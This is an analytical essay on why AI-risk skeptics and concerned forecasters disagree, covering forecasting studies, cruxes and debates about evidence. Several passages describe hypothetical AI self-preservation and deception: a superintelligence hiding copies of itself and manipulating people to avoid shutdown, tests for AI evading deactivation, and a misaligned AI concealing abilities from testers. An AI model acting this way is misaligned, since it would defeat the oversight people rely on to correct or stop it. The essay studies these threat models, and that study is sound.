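Some objections don't reveal how likely the person making them thinks extinction is. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. That could be true whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 50%. Another is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, so it is enough to work on those. This objection is mainly about how to reduce the risk. People who make either objection may also have a low estimate of the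 risk, but refuting the objection wouldn't necessarily change their estimate.

The remaining objection is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful, malevolent computer in the first place. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would want to preserve them until machines could run the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that people would notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and would turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Pinker's advice concerns whether anyone builds such a system, but the other two arguments dispute Carlsmith's fifth premise, which accounted for most of the superforecasters' gap.

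Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money by trading, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think it is more promising to stop before building one. But developers would have to recognize the danger in advance and agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

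The point about the pause is good, but the rest of the reply is less likely to persuade a skeptic, because it defines superintelligence as far exceeding people in virtually every domain. Almost any safeguard fails against such a system. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, and people might well be able to contain those, perhaps with the help of other AI. A skeptic could grant everything Swoboda and colleagues say about superintelligence and still give the fifth premise a probability of 5%.

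Other critics deny the third premise. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it gradually, as they did with jet engines.

### Extracting the premises by algorithm

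LeCun made that case on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose long interviews have featured many prominent people from both camps. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) collected transcripts of 463 episodes from 2018 to April 2025 and used language models to compare what the guests had said. Two models independently summarized each guest's views on AI and broke them into premises and a conclusion. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models also added unstated premises that the conclusion seemed to require.

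This produced 82 arguments about existential risk: 43 pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of these, the models looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict between premises that didn't follow from another conflict, and labeled it by type. The last column below shows how often each type would come up if the models had picked premises at random.

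| Type of premise | What it does | Root divergences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Says what leads to what | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | Predicts something without giving a cause | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | Describes the present or past | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | Says what a term means | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | Says what is good or bad | 1% | 15% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree about how AI works and what it will do, and hardly at all about values. They grouped the causal disputes by theme and found the same division throughout. Optimists treat AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect advanced AI to develop properties that nobody designed or foresaw.

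The division between design and emergence is plausible and fits Carlsmith's third premise well. The percentages are less reliable because the categories overlap. For LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the root divergence was between "AI behavior can be controlled through design" and the claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models labeled this divergence factual, but since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, they could just as well have labeled it a forecast, or a causal claim about what design can achieve.

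The low figure for moral disagreement is partly a product of the method. Guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models filled them in with obvious values, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. When both sides are given the same values, the models will find few conflicts between them. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's final premise 40%, which suggests that some disagreement about values exists and that people have to be asked about it directly.

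The number of pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. All 1,072 pairs come from 69 arguments, and one argument from an optimist can appear in as many as 43 pairs. The models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time, but models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake.

The biggest limitation is that no guest confirmed any of the results. Truong and colleagues say they analyzed the arguments guests expressed, which may differ from the guests' reasons for believing the conclusion. Researchers could still ask most of the guests. For example, they could show LeCun and Yampolskiy the supposed root of their disagreement and ask each how much his estimate of the risk would change if he turned out to be wrong about it.

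## Do they expect different events, and when?

Carlsmith's premises all share the same deadline, 2070, so they can't separate someone who thinks AI will never take over from someone who thinks it will do so in 400 years. They also cover little of what might happen in the next few years, when the camps may expect very different things. If different expectations explain the gap, it should mostly close once both camps suppose that the same event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with the 37 questions in their 2023 study. Most of the gap remained, whichever event participants supposed. The camps came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters.

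### What the camps expected by 2030

The camps disagreed about the near future. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the median skeptic gave 10%. The concerned group's median was 17% for AI causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within a three-day period, and the skeptics' was 3%. The medians were 10% and 2% for an AI writing and releasing, without being asked, software that is better than itself at writing AI.

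On some questions, the skeptics expected more AI progress than the concerned camp did. They gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, compared with the concerned camp's 65%, and a 20% chance that it would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics, compared with 10%. The camps nearly agreed on some other events, including an armed conflict between China and Taiwan (30% for the concerned camp and 25% for the skeptics) and an enforced international pause in AI research (5% and 3%).

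The direction of a disagreement could even depend on how long people thought. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned camp gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and the skeptics gave 15%. In the one-hour version, which required five of the 12, the concerned camp's median fell to 36% and the skeptics' rose to 50%, so it is unclear which camp expected more regulation.

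### The best convergent crux

The METR question was expected to bring the most people together. It was about whether testers would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. One of the METR question's two versions was the best convergent crux for 49 of these pairs. No other question was the best for more than 11 pairs, even counting both versions of questions that had two.

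Even this question would settle little for Blake and Yael, whose gap of 22.7 percentage points should shrink by only about one point. Nearly all of that narrowing comes from their different expectations about the tests. Yael would go to 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no. Replacing Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes with Blake's 15%, while keeping what Yael would conclude from each answer, gives:

(15% × 30.5%) + (85% × 19.4%) = 21.1%

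Yael would still be more than 100 times as worried as Blake. Their disagreement about this event accounts for 1.8 of the 22.7 points between them, or about 8%.

For other pairs, the question explains more of the disagreement. Riley, who put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, gave a 55% chance that the answer would be yes, while Flint, who put the risk at 1.1%, gave a 1% chance. By the study's estimate, learning the answer would remove an expected 23% of their disagreement, partly because they differ so much on how likely the finding is. If the testers find nothing, Riley's estimate of the risk would fall to 23.9%, still more than 20 times Flint's.

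Whether or not testers find these dangerous abilities by 2030, the two camps would mostly move in the same direction by different amounts. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned camp becoming less worried if testers find nothing, since several more years of progress would have passed without the abilities appearing. That camp's median forecast would then be 22.8%. If testers did find them, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a large change for a skeptic but a small one in percentage points. Most concerned participants would also become more worried, so the gap in percentage points could easily widen.

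Eight concerned participants would be more worried after a yes, but three would be less worried. Ume would go from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned AI clever enough to survive in the wild would probably be clever enough to hide this from its testers, so an AI that openly showed these abilities was probably aligned. Zoe would be a little less worried because such a finding would show that people were testing AI well.

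Skeptics also questioned what a yes would mean. Blake thought testers might push a model into showing these abilities under artificial conditions, and would have given a far lower probability to a model using them unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed the threshold. But Kim, who started at 0.02%, would go to 5% if the finding was real, because an AI able to spread like a virus might need only one mistake or one malicious person to set it off.

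### Questions that would change little or widen the gap

The table gives median forecasts for some of the study's strongest and weakest questions. The last column shows how much the answer should reduce or increase a typical pair's disagreement, measured by divergence.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Disagreement |
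|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | Narrows by 5.35% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | Narrows by 2.11% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result in some area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | Narrows by 1.43% |
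| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | No change |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Narrows by 0.09% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens by 0.03% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens by 1.95% |
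| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens by 10.33% |

Each number is a separate median, often from a different person, and some participants skipped questions, so a row doesn't describe any one person's complete view. For example, someone who starts at 25% couldn't coherently expect to be at 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no.

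A disagreement about events may not be a crux. The camps' median forecasts differed most on the testing law, by 70 points, but the typical member of either camp would keep the same forecast of catastrophe whether or not the law passed. Knowing that someone expects the law therefore reveals little about why they are worried.

Economic growth of 4% was just as uninformative, although people often discuss AI's near-term effect on the economy as a sign of what is coming. More than half of the participants in each camp saw it as irrelevant to the risk. Many saw no clear link between growth and AI, and many didn't consider 4% unusual, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

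Other questions probably failed because of their wording, so a weak result doesn't always show that a question's subject is unimportant. Both camps thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk, but a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of AI systems independently pursuing convergent goals moved neither camp's median. Ume thought examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley objected that the answer depended entirely on who judged what counted.

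The question about lethal technology mattered only to the skeptics, many of whom doubted that AI could kill everyone. A yes would raise their median forecast to 0.75%, four times what it would be after a no. The median concerned forecaster would not change their forecast, perhaps because they already assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would find the means. The question is useful for understanding skeptics, but learning the answer would do almost nothing to resolve the dispute.

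Both camps expect that METR will probably not find the dangerous abilities, and that result would reassure the concerned camp. They also expect that the five alignment researchers will probably not halve their estimates, but that result would make the concerned camp more worried. The median skeptic's estimate would stay the same whether or not the researchers halved theirs. The 10.33% widening is for Riley and Claire, an extreme pair.

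### How far skeptics could expect to move

A skeptic who starts very low can't expect to move far, whatever the questions are. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Likewise, they can give at most a 0.5% chance to reaching 20%, the concerned camp's final median.

Concerned participants have much more room to lower their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could coherently think there is a 75% chance that their estimate will fall to 0.1%, as long as they expected to become almost certain of catastrophe otherwise. Any exercise designed to find large expected changes will therefore find most of them in the concerned camp, even if both camps are equally open to evidence.

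The limit applies only to what skeptics can expect. If they are wrong about how likely an event is, they may change their minds much more than they predicted. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much skeptics would learn from the METR question using the concerned camp's probabilities for a yes, the skeptics' median value of information rose about 120-fold. In effect, the concerned camp expects skeptics to be surprised, and the researchers suggest that the two sides could bet on it.

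A red flag is an event that would raise someone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The largest for the skeptics was a pair of AI disasters within three years of each other, the first killing 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times as bad. This would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1.3%, but that skeptic gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening. If an AI decided on its own to influence a democratic election and succeeded, the estimate would rise to between 1% and 1.5%, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. The clearest red flag for the concerned camp was a war between major powers, which would raise their median estimate from 25% to 40%.

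The researchers also looked for "green flags", the events that would reassure people most. One was a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, with a theoretical explanation of why it never would. This would lower the concerned group's median forecast to 8%, mostly because building such a model would require a much better understanding of how language models work. The skeptics' main green flag was a fall in corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level. This would lower their forecast to 0.05%, since powerful AI would be less likely to arrive in time to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

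The two camps' forecasts don't overlap even under these extreme suppositions. No single event would move the median concerned participant's forecast below 2% or the median skeptic's above about 1.5%. Several events together might move the medians past these limits, as in McCaslin and colleagues' combined forecasts.

### When AI becomes the main force in the world

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey about the longer run. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

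The disagreement appeared in the answers about power. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future and to hold at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants added that being displaced wouldn't necessarily be bad for people.

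Skeptics thus expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and AI that runs the world. From participants' written reasons and follow-up calls with three skeptics, Rosenberg and colleagues drew several explanations:

- The last 5% of tasks may include many important ones that still need people, as the last few difficulties held back self-driving cars.
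- AI may remain clumsy in the physical world long after it has mastered intellectual work. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, and skeptics thought control of physical resources would require physical skill.
- AI may run out of useful text to learn from. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.
- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned camp.

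Some skeptics also expected AI to remain a tool, or to merge gradually with humanity in a way that didn't fit the survey's categories, so 2450 may be a poor summary of their views.

The concerned camp expected the second step to come soon after the first, because AI would speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that books, trucks and computer chips had all made it easier to produce more books, trucks and chips without causing runaway growth. Google could already afford to hire many more AI researchers but didn't, so Kim doubted that a shortage of brainpower was holding progress back. Xander, from the concerned camp, replied that good researchers take years to find and train, whereas a company could cheaply run huge numbers of copies of an AI that did the same work. Dean, another skeptic, answered that those copies would need chips and data centers, which also take years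 to build.

This exchange came close to a testable crux. If hardware limits progress, AI researchers should speed it up only modestly, but if ideas are the limit, progress could accelerate quickly. The question about a 100-fold fall in computing needs is relevant because such a fast improvement would have to come from better methods rather than new factories. Both camps saw such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself, which helps explain why it was one of the better convergent cruxes.

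The concerned camp also gave more extreme forecasts for 2100. Its median participant gave a 38% chance that people would deploy powerful AI and that life would be excellent, with well-being in the median country above eight on a ten-point scale. (That score was about 5.7 when the researchers wrote the question.) The skeptics gave this outcome 13.5%. For middling well-being, between four and eight, the concerned camp gave 10% and the skeptics 25.5%. The concerned camp was both more afraid of AI and more hopeful about it because it expected AI to change the world far more by 2100.

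### How the gap changes with the date and the definition

The survey also asked about six severe outcomes of AI. Three were extinction caused by people using AI, by AI acting intentionally, or by accident. In the fourth, the human population fell below half its 2023 level. In the remaining two, well-being in the typical country dropped below four out of ten, either because people misused AI or because AI did harm that nobody directed.

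| When one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned camp gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome and the skeptics 30%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to 39.6% because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole. The concerned camp placed nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics placed most of theirs later. James, a skeptic, said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

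Even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, which is one of the study's most striking results and the main idea of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But the result reflects a change in both the deadline and the kinds of disaster that count. The next table separates these changes as far as the data allow, using the camps' final forecasts of existential catastrophe.

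| What counts, and by when | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six severe outcomes, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the six severe outcomes, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

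When only extinction or collapse by 2100 counts, the camps' forecasts differ by a factor of 167. Including the other severe outcomes reduces that factor to 4.6, and also extending the deadline reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widens the gap, and only the longer deadline narrows it. Whether the camps seem to disagree mostly about extinction or mostly about timing therefore depends on the measure.

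The survey also can't show whether skeptics think extinction is merely further off. They estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, but beyond that date they estimated only the combined chance of the six outcomes. A skeptic could give a 30% chance of something terrible in the next thousand years and still think AI will almost certainly never wipe people out.

The answers for 2100 suggest that the camps feared different things. The skeptics' median forecasts for the three forms of extinction add up to less than 0.1%. They gave a 1% chance to a halving of the population, 4% to very low well-being caused by misuse of AI (the survey's example was a global surveillance state), and 2.5% to very low well-being that nobody intended. They were therefore mostly concerned about a future in which billions of people survive but live badly. The concerned camp gave the two low well-being outcomes lower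 probabilities, 2% and 1%, but gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction. The camps' totals for the next thousand years are similar, but they may also be made up of different outcomes.

### The death of most of humanity

The concerned camp gave a 32% chance that 60% of humanity would die, and the skeptics gave 1%. Survivors in remote places wouldn't affect these answers, so the camps' large disagreement about extinction doesn't seem to be only about whether a few people would survive.

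The two camps disagree partly about whether humanity would survive a disaster that killed most people. Dividing each camp's forecast of existential catastrophe by its forecast for the death of 60% of humanity gives a rough estimate of how likely it thinks such a disaster is to end in existential catastrophe. The result is about 63% for the concerned camp and 12% for the skeptics. The estimate is rough because an existential catastrophe could unfold too slowly to kill 60% of people within five years.

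The skeptics' reasons were often geographical. Claire cited Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town reachable only by air or sea. Ike pointed to the more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea, who mostly grow their own food and would alone keep the world's population far above the study's threshold for collapse. Gus thought the logistics of killing everyone might be harder than inventing a weapon that could.

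Concerned participants replied that these obstacles might not last. Pascal imagined an AI spending years building up the economy and winning public support, until very few people lived anywhere hard to reach. Riley argued that an AI willing to kill 60% of people would probably have no reason to spare the rest, because they would be using resources it wanted and might fight back.

These arguments explain only the smaller part of the difference. The camps' probabilities differ by a factor of about five on whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe, but by a factor of 32 on whether one will happen by 2100. Even if the skeptics accepted everything Pascal and Riley said about remote survivors, their forecast of existential catastrophe could rise to only about 1%.

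This remaining difference may matter less for policy than for forecasting. Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Would explosive growth be good or bad news?

The camps also disagreed about the chance of explosive economic growth by 2070, which the study defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. The concerned camp's median probability was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, and their highest answer was 11.2%.

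Unlike the invented Alice and Bob, who disagreed only about whether such growth would happen, the real participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought that explosive growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. This split ran through both camps:

| If explosive growth happens, the risk of catastrophe is | Concerned | Skeptics |
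|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 |
| Lower | 6 | 2 |
| The same | 0 | 4 |

The question about growth was the most informative one for the concerned camp, giving them a median of 8.93% of the most they could learn, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. Learning the answer should widen the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by 5.34%. These results suggest that people would learn more about each other's views by discussing what growth would mean than by discussing whether it will happen, which is the subject of much of the public argument.

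Stella and Vincent, both in the concerned camp, interpreted explosive growth in opposite ways. Stella started at a 10% risk and would fall to 1% if it happened, because it would show that people had learned to control very capable AI. Vincent started at 30% and would rise to 60%, because an AI useful enough to transform the economy would probably have much in common with one able to destroy the world. Explosive growth would widen the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 59. Without it, Stella would be the more worried, at 19.8% to Vincent's 13.9%.

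Some of this split may come from a detail in the question's wording. The question excluded any output from AI that people didn't control, and Stella relied heavily on this when concluding that growth would be good news. Someone who missed the exclusion, or gave it little weight, could have imagined a boom run by AI that had already escaped control. Asking separately about growth with and without human control of AI would show whether Stella and Vincent were disagreeing about the same future.

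A split like this is hard to find without asking people for numbers. Truong and colleagues argue that their analysis of podcast interviews gives outsiders much the same picture of the debate as the 2023 collaboration. But they only compared optimists with pessimists, so their method couldn't have found two pessimists who would react to the same event in opposite ways.

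## Do they differ over what counts as evidence?

Forecasts in the 2023 study implied that learning the answer to any one question resolving by 2030 would, on average, remove only a small part of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Two people can accept the same facts about AI and still give very different chances of catastrophe if they disagree about how much weight to give those facts. On this view, the dispute comes from differences in people's standards of evidence, their starting assumptions and whom they trust. Asking more forecasting questions about AI would then help describe the dispute but wouldn't reduce it.

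This would explain why the skeptics barely moved, and why both camps could summarize most of each other's arguments without accepting them. It also fits an exchange that Rosenberg and colleagues describe. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned camp thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves. It is hard to think of a finding about AI that would settle which claim needs stronger evidence.

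### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin described disputes of this kind in a 1985 article, *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He argued that people can settle a question by argument only if they share a background of beliefs and procedures. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe will both accept a load test. In a deep disagreement, people disagree about the background, so neither side can offer anything the other recognizes as a reason. Opponents in the abortion debate, for example, can agree on the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Fogelin thought that even unbiased, consistent and careful people could have deep disagreements, and that argument could not resolve them.

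Other philosophers found this too pessimistic. Richard Feldman argued that two people who can't settle a question may still resolve their disagreement rationally if both suspend judgment. That is hard with AI risk because there is no neutral probability to adopt. Some people defend 50%, others defend 1%, and others refuse to give a number.

The AI dispute seems shallower than Fogelin's examples. Both camps express their beliefs as probabilities and accept that theoretical arguments and historical comparisons can mislead. The median skeptic would become ten times as worried if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. The camps have enough in common to argue, but they give different weight to the same considerations.

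### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look odd. If two people start with the same prior probabilities and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both people update their beliefs correctly and that this is common knowledge. They don't have to share their evidence, because an estimate from someone who reasons correctly is itself evidence.

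Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Mia and Tom each estimate the chance that it is 3 or 4. Mia learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number, and Tom learns which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. Each knows what the other's groups are. The number is 1, so Mia learns that it is in 1–3 and estimates one in three, while Tom learns that it is in 1–4 and estimates one in two.

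1. Mia announces one in three. Tom learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if her hint had been 4–6. He announces one in two.
2. Tom's answer reveals that the number is between 1 and 4, which Mia already knew. She repeats one in three.
3. Tom now learns something. If Mia's hint had been 4–6, she would have worked out that the number was 4 and said 100%. He rules out 4 and changes his estimate to one in three.

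They now agree, though neither has revealed a hint. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement when the number of possibilities is finite.

The 2023 participants discussed their estimates for two months and ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. They had plenty of time to learn each other's numbers, although that falls short of strict common knowledge. The common prior and confidence in each other's reasoning are the conditions more likely to have failed.

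Different priors alone could keep the camps disagreeing for a long time. Evidence multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by how many times more likely that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To move a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%, that factor would have to be about 208. The same evidence, given the same weight, would move a concerned person from 20% to about 98%.

Trust matters because Mia's repeated answer is informative only if Tom is sure she reasons correctly. If he thought she might just be stubborn, he would have less reason to change his own answer. Blake, one of the skeptics, thought the concerned camp spent too much time among like-minded people, inventing scenarios that would have little to do with reality. Someone who believes that will not treat the camp's 20% as a summary of good evidence.

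The theorem doesn't show that either camp is irrational. Some economists, following John Harsanyi, think rational people with the same information should have the same prior, while others think their priors can differ. But anyone who keeps their forecast after hearing from well-informed opponents has to believe that their own starting assumptions, evidence or reasoning is better, and they ought to be able to say which and why.

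### Default success and default failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, described two ways of reasoning about extinction. In "default success", which Teshi thought typical of skeptics, a person lists what must go wrong for everyone to die and multiplies the probabilities. In "default failure", a person lists what must go right for people to survive and multiplies those probabilities. Three skeptics said the long chain of steps to extinction was their main disagreement with the concerned camp. Wesley, from the concerned camp, told Blake on a call that very few possible futures would leave humans alive.

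Both calculations should give the same answer, because the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and lists five requirements for avoiding it should give each requirement an average probability of about 99.98%, assuming the earlier ones are met. A concerned person who puts the chance at 20% and lists five steps to catastrophe should give each step an average of about 72%. If someone finds their own average hard to believe, their forecast depends partly on which list they wrote. Asking every participant to do both calculations would have been an easy way to test how much this matters.

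The camps also chose different reference classes, the sets of past events used to judge how likely a new one is. Skeptics compared AI to technologies that spread slowly and to false alarms, such as the fear that computers would fail in 2000. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, or argued that AI would change the world too much for any precedent to help. Comparisons with how humans treat other species could also support the opposite conclusion, since, as Blake pointed out, people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill them all.

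Facts can still matter once someone has chosen a reference class, as they did for the concerned participant who became less worried after learning more about past extinctions.

The researchers inferred all this from participants' comments and did not test it. They said that a detailed analysis of worldviews was beyond the project's scope and that they didn't know why the camps reasoned differently. Possible explanations were training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI.

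Participants' numbers only loosely fit the pattern that skeptics distrust theory but respond to demonstrations. If the pattern held, a finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown should move skeptics a lot. It would move Kim from 0.02% to 5%, which multiplies the odds by about 260. But it would move Blake, also a skeptic, only from 0.20% to 0.22%, a factor of 1.1. For Yael, from the concerned camp, the factor is about 1.5. Blake therefore weighs this finding much more like Yael than like Kim.

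### Trust in one's own experts

Each camp's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For the concerned camp, the question was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. This was also the study's strongest divergent crux. The answer would give the median concerned participant 2.43% of the most they could learn, and the median skeptic nothing. For the skeptics, the best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. The answer would give them 1.15% and the concerned camp 0.43%. The median skeptic's forecast would be 1% if superforecasters became more worried and 0.02% if they didn't.

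Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all. Gus said, "They seem to think very differently to me", and saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that surprising evidence had turned up, rather than simply copy their peers.

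The contrast between the camps is weaker than it looks. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, so in answering the question about superforecasters they were partly forecasting how worried they themselves would be in a world where people like them had become worried. The two questions also ran in opposite directions, with superforecasters becoming more worried and alignment researchers less. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't learn much from reassurance. Even if that skeptic saw a 3% chance that alignment researchers would become less worried, and would halve their own forecast if it happened, the question would provide only about 0.06% of the maximum value of information. A fairer comparison would include both groups becoming more worried and both becoming less worried.

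Relations between prominent opponents can be much worse than in the study. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says he declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". People who see an opponent this way are unlikely to treat the opponent's estimate as evidence.

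### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Pinker described Alexander's estimate of a 25–30% risk as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a fuller case for a similar view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which argues that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy.

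In their view, a forecaster can justify an estimate to a skeptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use theory to extrapolate to large ones. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on their track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better logarithmic score. That score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens,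 so an unsure forecaster has reason to err on the high side.

The hundred million comes largely from the setup, in which few of the events are rare and the forecasters don't answer the same questions. If both forecast the same thousand independent events, each with a true probability of 0.1%, about one should happen. The cautious forecaster would expect ten, and the difference would usually be obvious. Collecting a thousand such questions would be difficult but possible. The problem of precedent is harder to solve, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

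They also have a political reason for ignoring forecasters' risk estimates in policy. They think a democratic government must be able to justify restrictions to the people who are worse off because of them, and that it can't do so with an unexplained number. In their view, this puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

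### Waiting for better evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their argument. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even though some are true. Strict rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus. But the rules also let people with different priors agree once the evidence is strong enough. If evidence multiplied everyone's odds of catastrophe by 10,000, forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would become about 92% and 99.96%.

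Cotra doesn't want governments to relax these standards, because she expects that they would then be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. But science may be too slow for AI. A randomized trial by METR suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design broke down because some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards, partly because rapid progress gives them so much to study.

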